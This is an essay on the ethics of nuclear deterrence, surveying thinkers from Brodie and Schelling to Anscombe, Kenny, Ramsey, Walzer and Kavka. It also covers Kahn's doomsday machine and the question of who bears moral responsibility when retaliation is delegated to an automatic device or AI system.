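# The Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence and of Retaliatory Threats Held by Machines

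## Nuclear retaliation and the moral terms used to judge it

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Carrying out the threat would kill a great many people who had no part in the attack, which is wrong according to most moral views. Governments have still relied on the threat since the early Cold War, and its defenders credit it with the long absence of war between the great powers. Philosophers, theologians and strategists disagree about whether it can be right to threaten something it would be wrong to do. Far fewer writers have asked what changes if people leave the retaliation to a machine, meaning an automatic device or an AI system that, once switched on, would carry out the threat with no further human decision.

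The threat of nuclear retaliation is ongoing. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks the world's armaments, estimated that nine states held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026 and had deployed 4,012 of them.

### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening harm in response. Unlike defense, it works only through the attacker's beliefs, whereas an interceptor missile stops an attack whatever the attacker believes. The American strategist Bernard Brodie set out the nuclear version in 1946, three years before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. According to *Collections: Nuclear Deterrence 101*, a history blog's introduction to the theory, Brodie reasoned that no adequate defense against the bomb existed and that having more bombs than the enemy would be little comfort to a country whose cities lay in ruins, so only the fear of retaliation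 could protect anyone. He added that "the prediction is more important than the fact," meaning that retaliation did not have to be certain as long as the enemy thought it likely enough.

Strategists call an attack that opens a nuclear war a first strike, and retaliation with the surviving weapons a second strike. In 1958 Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued that a dependable second strike was hard to secure. The weapons must be safe to keep in peacetime and must survive the enemy's attack. Someone must then be able to decide to retaliate and get the order through, and the weapons must reach enemy territory, penetrate its defenses and still do enough damage. Each stage reduces the number of weapons that can hit their targets. For example, if a state with 1,000 warheads lost half to the first strike, a fifth of the remainder to broken communications and a quarter of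 the rest to enemy defenses, it could land 300. A state that hopes never to fire a missile may therefore build far more of them than it would need to destroy its enemy. It may also spread its weapons among silos, bombers and submarines so that no single attack can destroy them all.

Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, called this capability "assured destruction" in 1964. When two rivals both have it, the condition is called mutual assured destruction. Neither side gains by striking first, because the other could still destroy it in return. This remains true only while both sides can still retaliate after being attacked. Wohlstetter worried that a technical advance might let one side disarm the other, and so tempt that side to attack while it had the chance.

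The choice of targets matters a good deal to the moral argument. A state can aim at cities, which strategists call countervalue targeting, or at the enemy's nuclear forces, which they call counterforce. Acton writes in *Optimal Deterrence* that most people who have thought about it probably assume American weapons would fall on an enemy's population. The United States insists that it does not intentionally target civilians. It aims at enemy missiles, submarines, bombers, bases and command systems, largely to limit the damage it would suffer. Acton thinks the risks of this policy outweigh its benefits. Enemy forces are too hard to destroy for the benefit to be large, and a government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to use them early. Acton would aim at conventional forces and war industry instead. The policy may be changing. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good,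 the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reports that the official leading a Pentagon review of nuclear strategy wants to give damage limitation less weight, though not necessarily to drop it.

### When the threat has failed

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the American philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) described a superpower, "nation N," whose rival has obliterated it in a surprise attack despite N's threat to retaliate. Retaliation could no longer prevent the attack, which was the purpose of the threat. It would punish the leaders who ordered the attack and keep them from dominating the postwar world. But it would also kill many millions of innocent civilians, inside and outside the attacking country, and immeasurably set back the world's recovery. The added fallout might be enough to end the human race.

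A survivor might still have reasons to fire. *Nuclear Intentions* (Dworkin, 1985) mentions deterring later offenders, keeping one's word, and imposing a deserved sanction. These reasons are weak in N's case. A destroyed country has little left to protect by deterring anyone, and most of the people the missiles would hit would have done nothing to deserve it.

If retaliation would be pointless, the enemy can work that out beforehand and has little reason to expect it. This is the problem of credibility, the degree to which the threatened party believes that the other side would carry out its threat. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* traces the problem to a school of strategic thought of the 1950s, whose members conceded that a full-scale nuclear exchange would be suicidal and hence irrational, but still defended seriously threatening one.

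Strategists have tried several ways to make nuclear threats believable. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed what he called the threat that leaves something to chance, which Weiner, in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*, treats as the standard account of how such threats became believable. A leader who uses it lets the enemy see that a crisis could slip out of his control, so that, in Schelling's words, "even I can't be altogether sure" what would happen. He does this without pretending that he would calmly choose national suicide. Other planners have preferred limited nuclear strikes, which a leader might plausibly order. Weiner objects that limited strikes leave less room for error. The prospect of annihilation deters even an enemy whose values one has misread, whereas a limited strike has to hurt enough to stop the enemy without provoking a larger reply. A third approach is to remove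 the choice by building a device that fires whether or not anyone still wants it to.

### The rules of war and the theories behind them

Much of the moral debate uses the vocabulary of just war theory, the long tradition of thought about when a state may fight and what it may do in fighting. *Deterrence and Deontology* (McMahan, 1985) states two of the theory's rules of conduct that bear directly on nuclear weapons.

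Discrimination is the rule that those who fight must distinguish between combatants and noncombatants and never intentionally kill noncombatants. Firing a missile at a city to punish its inhabitants violates this rule. People can disagree about who counts as a noncombatant, but Dworkin points out that every reasonable definition includes young children and hospital patients, and that even someone who holds a whole nation responsible for its leaders must exempt people in other countries exposed to the fallout.

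Proportionality requires that the expected harm of an act not exceed the good it aims at, taking probabilities into account. A strike on a remote missile base could fail this test without directly killing any civilians if it were likely to set off an all-out exchange. McMahan admits that these comparisons are rough. Nobody knows how to weigh a given number of lives against the liberty of a given number of people.

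A rule against intentional killing needs some way of telling what a person intends, and for this many writers turn to the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defense. The doctrine is that one may sometimes cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. In a traditional Catholic formulation, four conditions apply:

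- the act is good in itself, or at least indifferent;
- the agent does not will the bad effect, and would avoid it if he could get the good effect without it;
- the good effect does not come about by way of the bad one;
- the good is large enough to make up for the harm.

Under the doctrine of double effect, a commander may be permitted to destroy a submarine base while foreseeing deaths in the town beside it, but not to bomb the town to break the enemy's will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the harm must still be proportionate and that the agent must try to keep it small, though people often misread the doctrine as excusing any unintended death.

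The line is also harder to draw than the bombing example suggests. McMahan considers the use of small nuclear weapons on a European battlefield with civilians living nearby. A 1982 British study, *The Church and the Bomb*, held that anyone who chose such weapons would intend the civilians' deaths. Others reply that the army would have achieved its purpose just as well had the civilians been elsewhere, so it did not intend to kill them. By the same test, a threat against a city does target civilians if the inhabitants are the hostages, because moving them to safety would defeat the threat's purpose.

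Moral views differ on how strict these rules are. Absolutism is the view that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences of not doing them. An absolutist about killing the innocent would forbid a president to burn one enemy city even if that were the only way to save ten others. Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good or bad its results are. A consequentialist would approve of a nuclear threat if it led to less harm than any alternative, and otherwise condemn it. Hurka notes in *Proportionality and Necessity* that just war theory is not consequentialist, because it can forbid a war with the best overall outcome if that war lacks a just cause. Many philosophers hold views between absolutism and consequentialism, accepting firm prohibitions but allowing exceptions to prevent a catastrophe. Writers on deterrence often use the broader word "deontological"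 for any view on which it matters what a person does, and not only what results.

A little arithmetic shows why consequentialists can favor a threat and oppose its execution. Let *p* be the chance of an attack without the threat and *q* the chance with it. Let *L* be the deaths that an attack would cause and *R* the further deaths from certain retaliation. The threat lowers the expected number of deaths when

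*q*(*L* + *R*) < *pL*.

If the chance of attack is 10 percent without the threat and 1 percent with it, and *L* and *R* are both 50 million, the threat reduces expected deaths from 5 million to 1 million. Once the attack has happened, though, firing would raise the deaths from 50 million to 100 million, so the same concern for lives counts against it. These numbers are made up, and they leave out accidental war, which could reverse the result. Dworkin quotes a State Department official who said of all the talk of calculated risk, "I have never seen a calculation," and suspects that real calculations are not much better founded than this one.

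### What it is to intend to retaliate

Before an attack, a government can have at most a conditional intention to retaliate, which is an intention to act if a stated condition comes about. In *Conditional Intentions*, Ferrero (2009) argues that such an intention is in force from the moment someone forms it, even before the condition is met. A person who intends to act if attacked must already do what is needed to be able to act. Nuclear states do this by training crews, loading targets and running radars to detect an attack.

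Ferrero also holds that a conditional intention becomes moot, rather than being carried out, if its condition never arises. In one of his examples, from Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, the peasant Masetto intends to beat the Don if the Don tries to seduce Masetto's fiancée. Masetto would much rather the Don never tried, and may work to prevent it, but he has to stay ready to fight. Deterrent intentions share this structure, and Dworkin points out that the government also forms the intention, and makes it known, so that the occasion to act on it will not arise.

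Intending to retaliate is different from wishing to, since a president may dread firing and still be resolved to fire. Kavka distinguishes the desire to have an intention from the desire to act on it. A leader may want to have the intention to retaliate because of its effect on the enemy, and still very much want not to retaliate.

A conditional intention also differs from a prediction. A president who thinks, "If they hit us I will probably lose my head and launch," has predicted his own behavior without committing himself to anything. A bluffing leader issues the threat while intending not to carry it out, and an undecided leader issues it without having decided whether to carry it out. Both may look the same to observers as a sincere leader, and all three may deter. But they differ in what they are prepared to do, which matters greatly to anyone who judges people by their intentions.

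### The standard argument against deterrence

The best-known moral objection to nuclear deterrence puts these ideas together. McMahan, who calls it the Deontologist's Argument, sets it out in three steps:

1. It would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways that deterrence requires a state to threaten.
2. It is wrong to intend, even conditionally, to do what it would be wrong to do.
3. Any credible policy of nuclear deterrence requires a conditional intention to use the weapons in those ways.

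If all three premises are true, deterrence is wrong even when it works and nobody ever fires a missile. The usual defense of deterrence, that the weapons stay in their silos, would therefore not rebut the argument.

Each step has its opponents. One objection to the first is that a limited strike on a remote military target might be both discriminate and proportionate. McMahan grants the possibility but doubts that it helps, since the threat of a limited strike is frightening because the strike might escalate into something much larger. A few people have defended even attacks on cities. Kavka named the second step the wrongful intentions principle and rejected it, arguing that an intention can do good by its effect on others, though the principle looks almost self-evident. McMahan rejects the argument on different grounds, holding that deterrence is wrong because of the risk that the weapons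 will be used.

Those who deny the third step say that leaders may be bluffing or may not have decided whether to retaliate. McMahan answers that a nuclear force needs a long chain of command whose officers are ready to fire when ordered, because an enemy would soon discover a bluff that ran through every rank. But Dworkin holds that officers under a bluffing president intend to obey orders, which is not the same as intending to retaliate. One can therefore accept that a working deterrent needs obedient people and still doubt that any of them has the guilty intention.

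That doubt grows when a machine controls retaliation. The Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations* cites a national report of May 2026 in which the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases. But Dworkin's essay describes a "retaliation machine" that would automatically launch American missiles at the attacker's homeland if nuclear weapons exploded over the United States. Dworkin argues that, for a consequentialist, the only difference from ordinary deterrence is that nobody can have second thoughts. This makes an attack less likely, because the threat is easier to believe, but makes retaliation certain if the attack comes. The three-step argument is harder to apply to the machine. Its third step requires someone who intends to retaliate, and there may be nobody alive to intend anything when the missiles launch. People did build the device, choose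 its targets and switch it on, knowing what it would do, but it is unclear whether anyone still intends a wrong if no person will decide to launch.

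## Threats, bluffs and the first doomsday machine, 1945 to 1977

The moral case against deterrence grew out of an older argument about bombing cities. In 1956 Oxford University proposed an honorary degree for Harry Truman, who as president had ordered the atomic attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic philosopher at the university, spoke against it and lost the vote. According to the Catholic Herald, her central claim was that anyone who chooses to kill innocent people as a means to an end commits murder, "one of the worst of human actions."

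### Murder and the willingness to commit it

In *War and Murder*, Anscombe (1961) counted people as innocent unless they took part in the wrong that the other side was fighting to stop. An army may therefore attack soldiers, supply lines and arms factories, but not people who grow crops or make clothes, even if their work sustains the enemy. Anscombe rejected pacifism and thought it had made the killing worse, because people who learn that all killing is wicked, and who see no way to avoid killing, "set no limits to it."

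Anscombe was hardest on fellow Catholics who used the doctrine of double effect to excuse the destruction of cities. They treated intention as something you could produce at will, by making "a little speech to yourself" about what you meant to be doing. A bomber could then direct his intention elsewhere and count the dead civilians as an accident. Anscombe answered that people intend the means they choose, whatever they tell themselves. This rules out the defense that a government practicing deterrence intends only peace, because if the threat is its means to peace, it intends the threat too. That leaves open whether it also intends to carry out the threat, which Anscombe hardly discussed. She wrote mainly about waging war, turning only at the end to Catholics who thought they must be prepared to massacre Russian cities.

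The British philosopher Anthony Kenny took up that question in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985). Kenny says it can be right to intend to imprison someone if a court convicts him, but wrong to intend to imprison him whatever the court decides. The condition makes the intention right because a conviction would make the imprisonment right. But Kenny thinks no attack could make it right to massacre the attacker's people, so adding "if they attack us" doesn't make the intention to massacre them right.

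Some theologians resisted this. One argument, which a newspaper columnist attributed to the priest Gerard Hughes, rested on the premise that having the intention was the only way to be sure that the occasion to act on it would never come. Bishop B.C. Butler replied that nobody can intend to respond to something he is certain will never happen. Kenny finds the reply decisive, but it works only against a claim of certainty. Someone who claims only that the intention makes an attack much less likely can still have the intention, and Butler has not shown that having it is wrong.

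Kenny accepts that national leaders need not intend to retaliate, since a deterrent can work as long as they keep the option open. He also accepts that an enemy mostly fears the power to retaliate, which McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, called the "existential" deterrent. But he argues that having this power can still be wrong, because a nation has it only if particular people are willing to use it. Everyone in the chain of command must be prepared to massacre millions when ordered, even though all the servicemen Kenny had spoken to hoped the order would never come. Kenny thinks soldiering is an honorable profession, and he finds it horrible that deterrence makes this willingness a mark of the good serviceman.

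Kenny proposes asking a defender of deterrence what he thinks he should do if it fails. If the defender would surrender, he and Kenny agree about the morality and have only risks and costs left to discuss. If he would fire, Kenny calls him "a man with murder in his heart."

Kenny knows that many people will think this willingness a small evil if it helps prevent war. He replies that leaders in a nuclear war would have no time for second thoughts. A Soviet cruise missile could reach its target in Europe in about ten minutes, so the plans and attitudes people had formed in peacetime would largely determine what they did. Willingness would therefore make massacre more likely, which is a good reason to care about it, but Kenny's main argument is that willingness is wrong even if no massacre ever happens.

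### Ramsey's babies and Ramsey's deterrent

The American Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey wanted to keep nuclear weapons without giving up the ban on murder. Providence (2019), a magazine of Christianity and foreign policy, credits him with helping to recover the idea of just war in two 1960s books written during the policy debates about deterrence.

Ramsey's best-known contribution is an argument against threatening cities. Suppose that nobody dies on the roads one holiday weekend because every driver has a baby tied to his front bumper. Ramsey says this would be no way to regulate traffic, even if it worked perfectly. The babies have done nothing, and the scheme uses them merely as a means of controlling other people. In the same way, a threat against a city uses its inhabitants as hostages for their government's conduct, and this is wrong even if they all survive.

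The American political theorist Michael Walzer thought Ramsey's comparison missed the point. In his 1977 book on the morality of war, he observed that babies tied to car bumpers would suffer a good deal, whereas people under nuclear threat lead normal lives and seldom think about it. Also, nobody in Ramsey's story is prepared to kill a baby on purpose. Walzer instead compared deterrence to a state trying to prevent murder by threatening to kill every murderer's family and friends. Such a policy would be repugnant even if it worked so well that the police never killed anyone, because they would be committed to murder. Walzer's comparison is closer to city-targeting, since it includes people who stand ready to kill. But Ramsey's shows that putting innocent people in danger to control others can be wrong even if nobody means to hurt them.

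Ramsey proposed that the United States keep its nuclear weapons but aim them only at military targets. Such a war would still kill so many civilians that the prospect would deter an attacker, but their deaths would be side effects, which double effect can permit. Ramsey admitted that the deaths might be out of proportion to the value of a particular target, but argued that one should judge the threat by the larger good it protects. For example, destroying a missile base might be disproportionate if it also killed a million people, while threatening to do so in order to preserve world peace might not be.

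Walzer objected that this lets a state threaten any number of deaths, provided it does not aim at the victims. He also doubted that a strategist could call the deaths incidental while depending on them. The political scientist Scott Sagan makes the same point about present-day law in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, writing that damage a government uses for deterrence "cannot be considered collateral." The objection is strong because Ramsey's threat, like a threat against a city, would lose most of its force if the civilians moved to safety. They are therefore hostages even though the missiles are not aimed at them.

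If the side effects were not frightening enough, Ramsey proposed relying on the enemy's uncertainty. A missile that can hit a base can also hit a city, so an enemy can never be sure that his cities are safe, however sincerely the other side promises to spare them. On this view, a state gets the benefit of a threat against cities without making one. If even that failed, Ramsey would have let the government appear committed to destroying cities without being so. The difficulty with this bluff is that the officers who would fire the missiles cannot all be told about it. Walzer objected more broadly that people keep these weapons because of what an enemy fears they might do with them, and are responsible for the threats they rely on, spoken or not.

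### Walzer's emergency

Walzer rejected Ramsey's solution. He agreed that nuclear deterrence was immoral by the ordinary rules of war but accepted it anyway, relying on the idea of a supreme emergency. *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (Lund, 2011) summarizes this as the view that a nation fighting a just war may attack noncombatants indiscriminately if this is truly necessary to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. Walzer denied that the exception covered Hiroshima, because the United States was already winning and could have offered Japan terms short of unconditional surrender.

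Walzer thought nuclear weapons had made supreme emergency a permanent condition. No ordinary defense would protect a state without a deterrent, which could face blackmail and foreign domination, or destruction if it resisted. He concluded that a state was therefore permitted to make an immoral threat, though it had to look for a way to stop. "We threaten evil in order not to do it," he wrote, and doing it would be so terrible that the threat seemed defensible by comparison.

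McMahan calls this claim absurd. A state that gave up its nuclear weapons could not use them, so it would not need a threat to keep itself from using them. That is right, but Walzer also held that the threat stops other states from attacking or dominating one's own, which disarmament would not do. The word "imminent" is a more awkward problem for Walzer. The exception was meant for a particular moment of danger, like Britain's in 1940, and is much harder to justify when it lasts for decades. Walzer saw this problem himself and wrote that supreme emergency is never a stable position. Lund reports that other critics think the exception conflicts with Walzer's attacks on utilitarianism and terrorism, but defends him as consistent.

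### The advantage of having fewer choices

While moralists asked whether anyone could rightly intend to retaliate, strategists worried that no enemy would believe the threat. Thomas Schelling answered in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party to a conflict can gain by having fewer options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, and an enemy who sees the fire knows the army will have to fight. Having fewer options would be a handicap for someone acting alone, but it can help in a conflict because it changes what the other side expects.

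According to Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017), by one of his former students, most classic American writing on deterrence was really about West Berlin. NATO could not defend the city with conventional forces, and a promise to commit national suicide for it was hard to believe. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" was meant for such cases. It relies on a partial loss of control, which could come from an accident, a third party's actions or a failure in "the machinery of decision." In a 1962 article, Schelling argued that American nuclear weapons in Europe were useful mainly because they made an invasion more likely to lead to a nuclear exchange, rather than because they would help win the land battle.

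A small calculation shows how a risk can be believable when a certainty is not. Let *r* be the chance that a move against Berlin ends in nuclear war. The Soviet leaders gain *g* if they take the city and lose *D* in a war. The Americans value the city at *v* and would lose *C*. The risk deters the Soviets if *rD* is greater than *g*, and the Americans can bear to run it if *rC* is less than *v*. Both are true when

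*g*/*D* < *r* < *v*/*C*.

If Berlin is worth 1 to the Soviets and 3 to the Americans, and each side would lose 100 in a war, any risk of war between 1 and 3 percent is high enough to deter the Soviets and low enough for the Americans to accept. If the Americans threatened certain war, they would have to lose 100 to protect something worth 3, and the Soviets would know it. The numbers are invented, and no real government could set a risk so exactly.

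A leader who runs such a risk need not intend a nuclear war, so the three-step argument may not apply to him. But his lack of intent would not make the people he endangers any safer. Sagan remarks that the problem with a threat that leaves something to chance is that the risk is real.

### Kahn's machine

In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, the RAND Corporation strategist Herman Kahn imagined a state that gave up all control over its retaliation. Air Force Magazine reprinted the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). For perhaps $10 billion, the state builds a device that can destroy all human life and buries it thousands of feet underground. A computer connects the device to hundreds of sensors across the United States and sets it off if, say, five nuclear bombs explode on American territory. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander later borrowed the machine's name for a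 thought experiment about punishment.

According to a Hudson Institute paper on his work, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, "non-accident prone" and controllable. The machine is frightening, and it is inexorable and persuasive because nobody needs the resolve to fire it. The price Kahn gave was low for something that might replace the rest of a country's defenses. On accidents, he set aside the possibility of coding errors, even though one error could end the human race. With that exception, he said, the machine seemed the "ideal" deterrent against direct attack.

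The doomsday machine lacks one property on Kahn's list, control. Kahn insisted that a planner must ask what happens if deterrence fails, and with this machine a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically." Nobody could intervene or make a final decision. Inexorability and control therefore conflict, because a threat becomes more inexorable as people lose the power to stop it. Kahn also thought that putting the machine under human command would not be enough, because no government would spend billions to give a few individuals the power to end the world.

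Kahn also considered a more ambitious version. In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (1960), he had distinguished deterring a direct attack from deterring very provocative acts and smaller aggressions. The "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine" was meant to deter all three. It would monitor world affairs and blow up the world if the Soviets violated a published code of forbidden acts. But the Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code. The first article of each code would probably forbid the other side to have a doomsday machine, so the two codes could not both be obeyed.

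Kahn did not want anyone to build doomsday machines. He was attacking the common belief that any nuclear war must be automatic and total. He thought a milder version of the machine, which he called the Homicide Pact, had come to seem normal. Under this pact, each side automatically destroys the other if deterrence fails. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) parodied the doomsday machine by having the Soviets build one without announcing it, so it could not deter anyone.

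Kahn mentioned "obvious moral and political reasons" against the doomsday machine in passing, but never asked whether it might remove a moral fault in deterrence as well as doubts about its credibility. Schelling, too, treated giving up control as a way to make threats credible. If deterrence is wrong because someone must intend a massacre, a device that needs no one to order the massacre might seem to avoid that wrong.

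Walzer considered that possibility in a footnote in 1977, imagining a computer that would release American missiles automatically after an attack on American cities. He held that the designers of the program, or the leaders who gave them their orders, would be responsible for the second attack, because they had planned it and intended it to happen if the first one did. He rejected the argument that the enemy would be responsible for both attacks because nobody on the American side made a decision between them. His reasoning is convincing for a leader who wants revenge, but less obviously so for one who builds the machine only to prevent an attack and would disconnect it, if he could, the moment the attack came.

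Ramsey's traffic story supports Walzer's answer, though neither man used it for this purpose. Nobody in the story decides to kill a baby, because a collision would do so automatically, but tying the babies to the cars was still wrong. Kenny's objection is harder to extend to a machine, because he condemned the willingness to massacre that deterrence requires of servicemen, and an automatic system would require it of far fewer people.

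## Kavka's three paradoxes of deterrence, 1978

Kavka agreed with Kenny that massacring the attacker's people would be wrong. But he argued that it might be right to form the intention to do it, and even right for a good person to try to become bad enough to form that intention. Prompted by Schelling's point that having fewer options can be an advantage, he looked for similar paradoxes in morality and found three. By paradoxes he meant claims that sound absurd but have convincing arguments for them.

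Later writers sometimes make Kavka's position sound milder than it was. Dill and Sagan's *Introduction* to a 2026 journal issue on nuclear law and ethics cites him for the view that a nuclear threat could be justified on consequentialist grounds if it made a nuclear exchange less likely, but that carrying it out could not be. Kavka defended sincere intentions to retaliate, which are harder to defend than threats because a threat can be a bluff. He also meant his argument to work for many people who reject consequentialism.

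### When only a real intention will do

Kavka's nation N believes that the threat of retaliation is its only reliable protection against a nuclear attack, or against blackmail that would let its rival dominate the world. Its leaders expect the threat to work if they mean it. If they were bluffing, a leak or a spy would probably give them away. They also know that retaliation would be wrong. Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation. Someone is in one when he reasonably and correctly believes four things:

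1. He probably has to intend, conditionally, to inflict a harmful sanction on innocent people if he is to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offense.
2. The intention would very likely deter the offense.
3. The offense and the sanction would both do very great harm, and the sanction would do about as much as the offense or less.
4. If the offense happened anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to apply the sanction.

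Kavka's definition rules out the easy replies that the leader should bluff, since a bluff would probably fail, and that retaliation might be justified, since he stipulates that it would not be. The word "correctly" also excludes a frightened government that only imagines it needs the threat.

An illustration with made-up numbers shows why the intention looks so attractive. Suppose that a strike by either side kills 100 million people, and that the chance of an attack on N is 10 percent if N has no intention to retaliate and 0.5 percent if it has one. Without the intention, the expected number of deaths is

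0.10 × 100 million = 10 million.

With the intention, an attack would lead to a second strike, so the expected number is

0.005 × (100 million + 100 million) = 1 million.

Forming the intention therefore saves 9 million lives on average.

On the same figures, much depends on whether N could bluff. If N bluffs, it never fires, so an attack kills 100 million people instead of 200 million. A bluff that reduced the chance of attack to 0.8 percent would bring expected deaths down to 800,000, fewer than under the sincere intention. The sincere intention leads to fewer expected deaths only if bluffing would leave the chance of attack above 1 percent.

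When Kavka reprinted the paper in his 1987 book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, he changed the third condition. The original compared the size of the two harms. The new version requires that a rational utilitarian assessment, taking probabilities into account, substantially favor having the intention. This is an improvement, because even if two strikes would be equally deadly, one has to know how much the intention reduces the chance of the first to decide whether to risk both.

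### The moral premise

Fewer expected deaths do not by themselves make an intention right, so Kavka needs a moral premise. He assumes that a person should perform the most useful act, meaning the one with the highest expected utility, whenever a very great deal of utility is at stake. He has in mind differences as large as the life or death of a very large number of people. He then narrows the assumption so that it applies only when

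- (i) the stakes are a great deal of negative utility, meaning harm to avoid and not just benefits to gain;
- (ii) people will probably suffer serious injustices if the agent does not perform the most useful act;
- (iii) performing that act involves at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil.

The restrictions to harm and injustice make the premise acceptable to philosophers such as Thomas Nagel and Robert Nozick, who would allow an exception to a firm moral rule to prevent a catastrophe. Kavka added restriction (iii) for absolutists. He uses "inherently evil" to mean the acts that absolutists always forbid, such as deliberately killing the innocent. Forming an intention kills nobody, though in the example above it gives N a 0.5 percent chance of committing a massacre. An absolutist can forbid massacres without forbidding every small risk of committing one.

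In a footnote, Kavka lists three ways to extend absolutism that would block some or all of his paradoxes: absolutely forbidding people to intend wrongdoing, to deliberately make themselves less virtuous, or to intentionally risk doing something inherently evil. Kenny's position already includes a ban on wrongful intentions, so the third restriction doesn't win him over. By 1987 Kavka claimed to accommodate only "some absolutists." The argument can't show that Kenny is inconsistent, but in the example, a government that followed his view would accept ten times as many expected deaths.

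In the book, Kavka also extended the premise to cases where nobody can calculate reliable probabilities, as long as some possible outcomes are enormously better or worse than others. Without that extension, the argument might never apply to real governments, since none has a reliable estimate of the chance of nuclear war.

### The wrongful intentions principle

The first paradox is that it can be right to form an intention to do something that one knows would be wrong. This contradicts the wrongful intentions principle, which Kavka stated in 1978 as "To intend to do what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong." He thought the principle so obvious that philosophers rarely asserted it, let alone defended it, though he found it at least implicit in Aquinas, Kant and even the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham.

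Kavka gave three reasons why it seems obvious that intending to do wrong is itself wrong. If a man sets out to commit murder and fails only because his victim dies of a heart attack first, we think him just as bad as a murderer. If he changes his mind beforehand, we think he has corrected a moral fault, which implies that the intention was one. And we often treat an intention as the beginning of the act, which makes it natural to judge the two alike.

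Making an intention to kill conditional does not seem to excuse it. Kavka imagines deciding to kill his neighbor if the neighbor insults him again, but by luck the neighbor never does. Kavka says that he would still be as bad, or nearly as bad, as if the insult had come and he had carried out the killing. The lack of an insult would not excuse him, just as a heart attack would not excuse the would-be murderer.

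The paradox follows from the definition and the premise. Retaliation would be wrong, because a special deterrent situation is one in which there are conclusive moral reasons against it. But forming the intention to retaliate is probably necessary to prevent a terrible injustice and very likely to succeed. It is by far the most useful thing to do and carries only a small risk of doing something inherently evil, so under the premise it is right.

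Kavka explains that intentions can have what he calls autonomous effects, which occur whether or not anyone carries out the intention. These effects usually matter little. A burglar's intention to rob a house does harm mainly by leading to a robbery, so it makes sense to judge the intention by the robbery. But an intention to retaliate works by influencing the enemy, and if it succeeds, nobody acts on it, which is why Kavka calls such intentions "self-stultifying." The wrongful intentions principle is based only on the intended act, so it omits nearly all the effects of a successful deterrent intention.

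The case of the neighbor is much less troubling once we consider these effects. The intention to kill him might discourage insults, but that benefit is trivial, and killing someone over an insult is monstrous. We can condemn that intention without deciding how to judge one that would probably save millions of people.

Two critics offered harder cases, which Kavka answered in 1987. The philosopher Douglas Lackey imagined someone who intends to spit in the face of any member of a certain minority he meets, while knowing that he will probably never meet one. Kavka replied that this intention prevents nothing, and changed the case so that it prevents a massacre. In his version, your family will massacre members of the minority if any of them approaches you. Only the prospect of a rebuff reliably keeps them away, and their spies would detect a bluff. Kavka thinks you may then form the intention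 to spit. James Sterba's case was a gunman who sincerely threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money. His intention is meant to deter you from refusing, it will probably succeed, and it is clearly wrong. Kavka supposes instead that you stole the money from the gunman, who needs it for an emergency operation to save his child. He says it is then no longer clear that the gunman does wrong.

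These replies show that the critics had left out part of what makes deterrence hard to judge, but neither revised story closely resembles nation N's position. The spitter threatens innocent people only with an insult, and the gunman threatens to kill only the thief who wronged him. N's leaders intend to kill millions of people who have done nothing, and someone could accept both of Kavka's revised cases and still think that intention wrong.

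In *Nuclear deterrence, part I*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025) moves some way toward Kavka's view with a different argument. He imagines that you are trapped in a maze of lethal dangers while an expert gives you directions through headphones, and that you will survive only if you train yourself to obey at once, without thinking. This training would dispose you to shoot an innocent person if the expert told you to, but you are morally certain that he is benevolent and never will. Pruss used to think it wrong to acquire any disposition to do wrong, but now thinks it permissible in a case like this.

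The maze is a good counterexample to a simple rule against such dispositions, but it supports deterrence less than it appears to. Your readiness to shoot an innocent person does not help you get out, and you would be glad to be rid of it. N's leaders, however, need their readiness to kill innocent people because it frightens the enemy. Pruss also relies on moral certainty that the occasion for wrongdoing will not arise, whereas Kavka requires only that deterrence be very likely to work. Pruss says he would not know what to think if there were a 10 percent chance that the expert was not so benevolent.

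### A right act that a good person cannot perform

The second paradox is that a rational and morally good leader cannot form the intention to retaliate, even if forming it is right and he should want to. Kavka argues that the leader knows he would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. If he does not accept them as conclusive for him, he is not a good person. If he does accept them, but other motives are so strong that he is disposed to retaliate anyway, he is not rational. Kavka writes that he is a captive in "the prison of his own virtue." A vengeful leader, who wants to punish the attackers whatever the harm to anyone else, can form the intention without difficulty.

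This contradicts what Kavka calls the right-good principle, according to which an act is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in the same situation. Most people would make exceptions for good people who are ignorant or weak. But the leader here knows all the relevant facts, and the problem arises because he is too good.

Kavka says that a leader who promises himself he will retaliate is only trying to form the intention. Perhaps a few exceptional people can give themselves a disposition to act by making a pledge. Even then the intention would not be rational, because a rational intention to do something has to come from one's view of the reasons for doing it. The leader has excellent reasons for having the intention, but none that he thinks good enough for carrying it out. People can sometimes do things for no reason without being irrational, but it is irrational to intend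 something for no reason while recognizing strong reasons against it. Kavka later isolated the same difficulty in his toxin puzzle, in which someone is offered a fortune merely for intending to drink something that will make him ill.

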